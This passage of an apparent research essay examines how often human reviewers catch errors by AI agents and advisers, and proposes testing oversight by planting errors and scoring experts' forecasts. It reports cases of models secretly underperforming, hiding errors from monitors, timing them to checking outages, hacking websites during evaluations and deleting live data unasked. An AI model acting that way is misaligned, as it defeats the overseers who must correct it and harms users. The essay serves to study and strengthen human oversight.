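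The 76% average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the doctors matched the comparison group's 90.5% on those, they were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, since the two figures average to 76%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have followed advice they never read, so those who did read it probably did worse than 62%.

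*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had an even larger effect. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had rated a set of mammograms. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The "AI" was simulated and was not a language model, but the early run of correct ratings resembles what a reviewer sees when a real system usually works.

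### Why the rates differ

The next table compares the main results. The figure for the Pakistani trial is the estimate just calculated, and the figure for the dermatologists covers only those who answered correctly before seeing the advice.

| Task | Share of outputs that were wrong | Time per decision | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a coding agent's command | One planted in each session | Not reported | 14% |
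| Find and fix a silent bug | One-third, plus one-third with visible bugs | 6 minutes when missed, 11 when caught | 39% |
| Judge an AI-written assertion | Half | About 1.5 to 2 minutes | 49% |
| Judge a web agent's answer | Half | About 4 minutes | 54% |
| Diagnose a case with ChatGPT's advice | Half | Up to 12.5 minutes on average | About 62% |
| Keep a correct answer in dermatology | About one-eighth | Not reported | 65% |

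People caught the fewest errors where errors were rarest. This doesn't show that rarity was the cause, because the tasks also differed in many other ways and none of these experiments varied only the share of wrong outputs.

Review is still likely to be harder when errors are rare. In the assertion study, programmers rejected 49% of wrong assertions and 26% of correct ones. When half the assertions are wrong, about two in three rejections are justified. If only one assertion in 100 were wrong and programmers rejected wrong and correct assertions at the same rates, they would reject about 53 correct assertions for every wrong one they caught. Reviewers who raised that many false alarms would probably start to approve more and then miss more errors.

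*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a rare trial in which researchers did not plant the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. This suggests that specialists can withstand rare errors, at least when they examine the images themselves. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because some pathologists may have been wrong even without the AI's help. The trial also tested an image-analysis model rather than a language model.

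Time also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent almost twice as long on silent bugs they caught, but some of that time went into fixing them. The assertion study is better evidence that detection itself takes time, because its participants had nothing to fix. They took 123 seconds on average when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. A developer who faces dozens of permission prompts a day is unlikely to spend two minutes on each.

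Reviewers also need something that reveals the error, and it helps only if they examine it. In the coding study, participants readily identified the bugs that made the automatic check fail. In Anthropic's test, the prompt showed the dangerous commands, but 86% of testers approved them.

Skill had a mixed effect. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but radiologists showed a similar pattern. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between accuracy and programming experience. Reviewers who could do the task themselves seem to have an advantage, but years of experience do not guarantee it.

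Most of these experiments leave out errors that people notice too late to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes errors that nobody notices from errors that people notice but have little or no chance to stop. A programmer reviewing finished code can usually take another ten minutes, and Claude Code's prompts wait for an answer, but an agent that acts without asking may finish before anyone can intervene. For such an agent, the experiments' rates measure only how often people notice errors, and the chance of stopping an error in time would be lower.

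*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites an error that went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. The agent of Lovable, a company whose product builds apps from a description, wrote an access check that let in the people it was supposed to block.

How well reviewers catch errors may also depend on whether they face consequences for missing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how much people over-rely on automation appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. Participants in these studies risked little by approving bad work. One programmer in the coding study admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

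### Do explanations help?

Explanations from the AI may not help reviewers catch errors. In the assertion study, programmers were not significantly more accurate with an accurate comment describing the assertion than with no comment. Their accuracy was 54% with comments that left out part of what the assertion required and 63% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. The incomplete comments did make them significantly more confident.

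*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning also did not undo the influence of its biased answers, although the estimates are very imprecise.

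The dermatology study suggests why explanations can mislead. When the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought one did. When the model was right, doctors who had been wrong adopted its answer 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without. Doctors were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when a source seemed to support them, so the value of citations depends on how often they seem to support wrong answers. However, the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, and harder questions may have had both more convincing sources and less certain doctors, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

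*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. It also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. The dermatologists decided first, which may be one reason they kept 65% of their correct answers, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

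The format of an explanation can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that doctors' accuracy in diagnosing radiology cases differed greatly between formats. Neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy significantly over no advice. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so a format that did well would not necessarily help doctors reject a wrong answer.

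Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design a better display for reviewing a web agent's work. In their second study, participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the process was mainly what the flowchart showed. But each display came with different tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to catch.

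The researchers then built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new display, they found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they were wrong, their confidence was more than one point higher on a seven-point scale.

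The new display may have contributed to that false confidence because it used the agent's own record to mark requirements as complete. If the agent wrongly recorded a step as done, the reviewer saw a green tick. Any aid that takes its information from the agent can repeat the agent's errors in this way.

### Do warnings, feedback or training help?

People may be more alert after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came immediately after a task with a visible bug, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the bugs differed in difficulty. Over the whole study, participants fixed about 40% of silent bugs both before and after a visible one. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a warning at the start of a shift would have a lasting effect.

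Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants fixed 28% of silent bugs in the first round and 51% in the second. More of them recognised the bug in the second round, though they did not check more often. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which is reasonable in an experiment, but such suspicion may not last in ordinary work. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

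In the Pakistani trial, planted errors in the AI's advice lowered doctors' scores even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so its results can't show whether the course made the drop smaller.

### How people supervise their own agents

Outside experiments, people can stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. If dangerous commands were equally common in sessions with and without approvals, and users caught 13.6% of those they were asked to approve, approval prompts would stop about 11% of all dangerous commands for new users and 8% for experienced ones.

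Many users also reduce the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for many customers. *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A catch rate for these prompts therefore covers a shrinking part of how people supervise this agent.

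Approvals are only one kind of supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored its progress and reviewed the results. A developer who restricts what an agent can access may prevent errors that a catch rate would not count.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be right. But by Claude's own classification, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors passed without an interruption, so we can't calculate a catch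 rate from them.

People also supervise agents less when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so people have a second chance to correct many of the errors they miss at first.

Some harmful actions get past human approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. Like aviation accident files, they also leave out most cases in which someone said no.

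### Did anyone predict these rates?

None of these studies appears to have recorded a numerical forecast of its catch rate before measuring it. So they can't show whether experts would have been too optimistic about reviewers of AI, as nuclear analysts were about crews on the hardest tasks.

Kaufman and colleagues came closest, because they registered the hypothesis that comments would help programmers judge assertions before they ran the experiment. The results did not support it. The gap between how well people recognised correct and incorrect assertions was also much larger than the researchers had anticipated, but they had not given a numerical estimate beforehand.

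Several studies asked reviewers how confident they were in their judgments. In the coding study, participants who missed a silent bug rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. After they saw their first-round failures, their average confidence on tasks with silent bugs fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

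## What would a calibrated claim about catching AI agent errors require?

Developers of AI agents and lawmakers count on people to catch agents' errors, but they rarely state how many errors they expect people to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation. A calibrated claim would estimate the share of errors reviewers catch and give a range, and someone would check the estimate against the share they actually catch.

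### What developers and lawmakers claim

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested a web-browsing agent, lists user confirmations as a protection against the agent's mistakes. The agent asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email, so that users can "review its actions and correct mistakes or redirect it". As evidence, OpenAI reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate. For critical actions such as payments, the figure was between 99.9% and 100%.

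Those figures show that users usually get a chance to step in, but they don't measure how often users notice a mistake. If users caught 13.6% of the mistakes they were asked to approve, as the testers who approved Claude Code's commands did, confirmations would stop about 12% of all mistakes. The agent also has a "Watch Mode" for email and bank accounts, which pauses it when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This checks that someone is present, much as Tesla's cars checked for hands on the wheel.

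Developers make similar claims about the agents they use internally. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic classifier for models that try to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and "alerts a human". Because the classifier blocks the action itself, this safeguard depends little on what the human does. OpenAI has announced that monitors for its Astra model "trigger a security response to review and interrupt high risk activity". This describes what should follow an alert, but a safety analyst would still need to know how often the response comes in time.

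Few people have tested the last step, in which humans review what automatic monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

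Anthropic's risk reports also include a form of credit for human action. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition splits each risk into the chance that a model misbehaves, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. Human review can lower the last factor, but Anthropic states its conclusions about mitigation in words such as "likely". METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk assessment and agreed that the overall risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

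Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it expects. In 141,006 evaluation runs, models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. We can't calculate a catch rate from these incidents because nobody knows how many others Anthropic caught promptly.

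*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to override the system and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

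Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum rate at which human overseers must catch errors. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

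### Writing a claim that a test can contradict

"Our staff will catch the agent's mistakes" leaves out too much for anyone to test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes its effectiveness depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A testable claim has to settle all of these in advance. Imagine a company whose agents make 10,000 changes a day to customers' accounts, each of which a member of staff must approve. Its claim might look like this:

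| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Error type | The agent changes the wrong customer's account |
| Reviewers | The staff on duty, during ordinary shifts |
| Evidence they see | The customer's request, the proposed change and the account |
| Time allowed | Two minutes per change |
| Error frequency | About 1% of changes |
| Deadline | Before the change takes effect |
| False alarms | Reviewers reject no more than 5% of correct changes |
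| Catch rate | 95%, with a 90% range from 90% to 98% |

Whether an intervention counts as a catch depends on the deadline. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that measured only the time until review began would record a success after 18 minutes, but if the agent could have done serious damage within an hour, the intervention came too late.

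The claim must also specify which tools reviewers can use, because people who normally work with an automatic checker may do badly without it. Gan and Gan modelled organisations that choose how much to spend on keeping reviewers in practice. The one with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because the organisation had stopped giving staff routine practice. These results are simulated, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not predict any company's catch rate. A company whose safety argument relies on reviewers during a checker outage should test them with the checker switched off.

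A limit on false alarms is necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct work:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work scores about 2.5. One who catches 90% but rejects 20% of correct work scores about 2.1. The second reviewer catches more errors because they are more suspicious, not because they are better at telling errors from correct work. In a day with 9,900 correct changes, the first reviewer would raise 495 false alarms and the second 1,980.

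### Predicting first, then planting the errors

The experts predict the catch rate before the test. As in the Skua study, they each give a private estimate, discuss the question as a group, and then give a second private estimate. An analyst averages their distributions and records the result where nobody can change it. In this example, the panel's prediction is the 95% in the table.

Someone who is neither a reviewer nor one of the experts now plants 60 wrong changes in ordinary work, 20 a day for three days. The company's software must stop every planted change from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves it. There are about 100 real errors a day, so the planted ones raise the error rate only from 1% to 1.2%, and reviewers still see errors almost as rarely as usual. In a test where half the items are wrong, they would see errors far more often than in their normal work.

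Other industries already measure performance using test cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose correct results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients.

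Suppose the reviewers catch 48 of the 60 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68% to 89%, so the prediction of 95% fails. If reviewers really caught 95% of such errors, they would miss 12 or more out of 60 only about once in 28,000 tests. Even at 90%, the bottom of the experts' range, they would miss that many only about once in 70 tests.

This calculation treats the 60 results as independent. If six reviewers handled ten planted errors each, one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the 60 results would give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 62% to 92%. Spreading the planted errors over more reviewers reduces this problem.

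### Scoring and correcting the experts

One catch rate says little about which expert to trust next time. The company can learn more by showing the experts each planted error beforehand and asking how likely reviewers are to catch it. This produces 60 predictions per expert. A simple way to score them is the Brier score, which is the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. Lower scores are better. The table compares three invented experts.

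| Expert | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for every error | 0.183 |
| B | 80% for every error | 0.160 |
| C | 95% for 40 errors, of which reviewers caught 38, and 50% for 20 errors, of which they caught 10 | 0.115 |

Expert B predicted the overall rate exactly, but C is more useful because the company now knows which 20 errors need automatic protection. The company could give C more weight on the next panel. If it has tested at least ten error types, it could instead use Cooke's classical model to set the weights from the experts' ranges. Showing experts the planted errors may make them too optimistic, since they know what the reviewer has to find, but the company would see that in their scores.

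For the error type it has tested, the company should replace the experts' 95% with the measured 80% and its interval. The harder case is an error type it has not tested. The panel put the odds of a miss at 1 to 19, and the observed odds were 1 to 4, which is 4.75 times as high. Suppose the same panel now expects reviewers to catch 90% of a different error, so the odds of a miss are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.75 gives

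4.75 / (4.75 + 9) ≈ 0.35,

so the corrected catch rate is about 65%. Because the correction comes from only 60 planted errors, the figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

Such a correction makes sense only if the experts have misjudged several types of error in the same direction, which the nuclear analysts did not do. If the untested error could do serious harm, the company would do better to plant some examples of it.

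### What a good catch rate leaves behind

Even a high catch rate can leave many errors when agents do a lot of work. With 10,000 changes a day, 1% of them wrong and a catch rate of 90%, reviewers miss

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 10

errors a day, or 3,650 a year. At the measured 80% they miss 20 a day. To get down to one a day, they would have to catch 99%, and proving that they do takes 299 planted errors without a miss, as it took 299 drivers without a failure.

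Reviewing 10,000 changes a day at two minutes each takes 333 hours of work, which would occupy about 42 people for eight hours without a break. Companies with more active agents don't attempt to review everything. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week and that people review about 50 of them. They calculate that people see at most about one transcript in a million on the company's most-used internal platform.

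When reviewers see only what a monitor selects, their catch rate applies only to the errors that reach them. If the monitor sends them 70 of the day's 100 wrong changes and they catch 90% of those, the whole system catches 63 and misses 37. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting errors throughout the agents' activity, not just in the reviewers' queue, and counting those that both the monitor and the reviewers miss.

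A test of the whole system can also expose a monitor that has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. Flagged conversations never reached any review process, so the reviewers' skill made no difference. Testers could have found the fault by planting dangerous requests and checking whether they appeared in the review queue.

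A surge of alerts can overwhelm reviewers even if they judge each case well. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at 50 reviews a week, a backlog of 5,000 alerts would take nearly two years to clear. Staff would probably work faster in an emergency, but a catch rate measured in a quiet week would be weak evidence of how well they would cope. A company could test how well they cope by planting errors during a simulated surge.

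### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, adding the second reviewer cuts missed errors from ten a day to one. But two reviewers can share a weakness. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Suppose both reviewers use the company's manual, 8% of errors are impossible to recognise from it, and each reviewer misses about 2.2% of the rest. Each still misses about 10% overall, but just over 8% of errors get past both, so the second reviewer cuts missed errors only from ten a day to about eight.

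When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Two people looking at the same poor photograph may make the same mistake. Planting errors can show how much the second person helps.

To find out whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the company gives both the same 60 planted errors separately and counts how many of the first reviewer's misses the second catches. If the first misses 12 and the second catches 80% of errors whether or not the first caught them, the second should catch about 10 of the 12. If the second catches only 3, the pair catches 51 of the 60, or 85%, instead of the 96% expected if their misses were independent.

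The same caution applies when one of the reviewers is a machine. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they might have missed. This is good evidence that the monitor finds what employees notice, but we can't tell from it how many problems both missed, and those are the ones a second layer of protection is supposed to stop.

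Shared blind spots also weaken the argument that a misbehaving agent would have to try many times and would get caught at least once, which is how Mowshowitz reads one of Anthropic's claims. This argument can work even with a poor catch rate. If reviewers catch 14% of attempts and the attempts are independent, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent is using a method reviewers cannot recognise at all, and that they otherwise catch 20% of attempts. The average catch rate is still 14%, but the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to about 69%.

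### Are planted errors a fair test?

People who plant errors tend to choose ones they can think of, and reviewers can probably think of them too, so planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A company can reduce this problem by copying real errors from its own records, including ones that reviewers missed at the time. It can also compare the results for planted errors with what happens to real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review or after the work went into use.

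Suppose reviewers found 45 real errors during review and another 15 surfaced later. Their apparent catch rate is 75%, reassuringly close to the 80% for planted errors. But if 20 more errors remain undiscovered, the true rate is about 56%. The log becomes more complete as errors come to light, but some may never be discovered, and tests with planted errors can't include copies of an error that nobody has recognised.

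An agent that hides its errors is a more serious problem, because it may choose the errors that reviewers are worst at finding. In an assessment of Astra quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI said that if the model deliberately and secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option. The people chose that option 86% of the time, although some might have chosen it anyway.

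To measure how often reviewers catch deliberately hidden errors, testers can have a capable model write the planted errors and disguise them as well as it can. A company should report this catch rate separately from the rate for honest mistakes. If 10% of errors are hidden and reviewers catch 10% of those and 90% of the others, the combined rate of 82% obscures how rarely they catch hidden errors, which is the weakness that matters most. The test works only if the model writing the errors is at least as good at hiding them as the agent under review. A model that is trying to deceive its developers may also do a poor job of writing the test.

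An agent could also time its errors to coincide with an interruption in checking, as Gan and Gan mention. An average catch rate would not reveal this risk, so a company would need to plant errors during outages and handovers as well as on ordinary days.

New models can make a result out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitoring reveals less about what it is doing. Yet in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, hide more, or both. Planting the same errors in both models' work would show whether reviewers and monitors had become less effective, but not which model makes more errors.

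Two models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%. A company that changes models should therefore repeat the test, which takes only three days in the example. For a rare and serious error, collecting enough results might take longer than the model stays in use, and the company would have to rely on experts' predictions of how the change affects the catch rate. It could judge how far to trust those predictions from the experts' record on earlier changes.

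Reviewers may also be more careful when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think that planted-error tests probably overstate how well people detect real problems for this reason. One way to avoid this is to plant errors all year, as in airport screening, so that reviewers cannot be careful only during the test. They may become more alert in general, but this improves the real catch rate as well as the measured one, as long as the planting continues.

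Permanent testing stops working if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, for example because they all come from the same few templates. Comparing catch rates for old and new templates would reveal this. Reviewers might also mistake a real error for a planted one. That does little harm when the right response to both is to reject the change, but it could be dangerous if the real error also requires shutting the agent down at once.

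### How AI risk modellers use expert elicitation

Researchers have begun to use structured elicitation to estimate risks from AI, mostly to predict what people could do with its help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into steps and has experts translate a model's scores on standard tests into risk estimates. It cites the NRC's use of expert elicitation as a precedent.

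*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol, as Hemming and colleagues did in the Skua study. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every quantity in the risk model, at different levels of AI capability. The aim is to estimate uplift, meaning how much a language model increases the risk in a given scenario.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgments with new test results. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely discussed failure. An expert assessing human oversight could therefore be too pessimistic just after a publicised incident and too optimistic after a quiet year.

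Some researchers want to replace part of the panel with AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies language models as simulated experts that revise their estimates over several rounds. It cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants doubted whether elicitation would suit such new and technical questions, and noted that experts were scarce and the procedures costly. Some worried that nobody had shown that simulated experts work, but there was also strong interest in testing whether they do.

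None of these projects appears to have asked experts how often people catch an agent's errors. Catch rates would suit elicitation better than most of the quantities the projects estimate, because the predictions could be checked. A company can plant 60 errors and find out within a week how many its reviewers catch, but nobody can stage a hundred AI-assisted attacks on a power grid to test a forecast. Experts would also get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for good intuition. Simulated experts could predict catch rates for the same planted errors, and comparing their scores with those of human experts would show whether they do better or just cost less.
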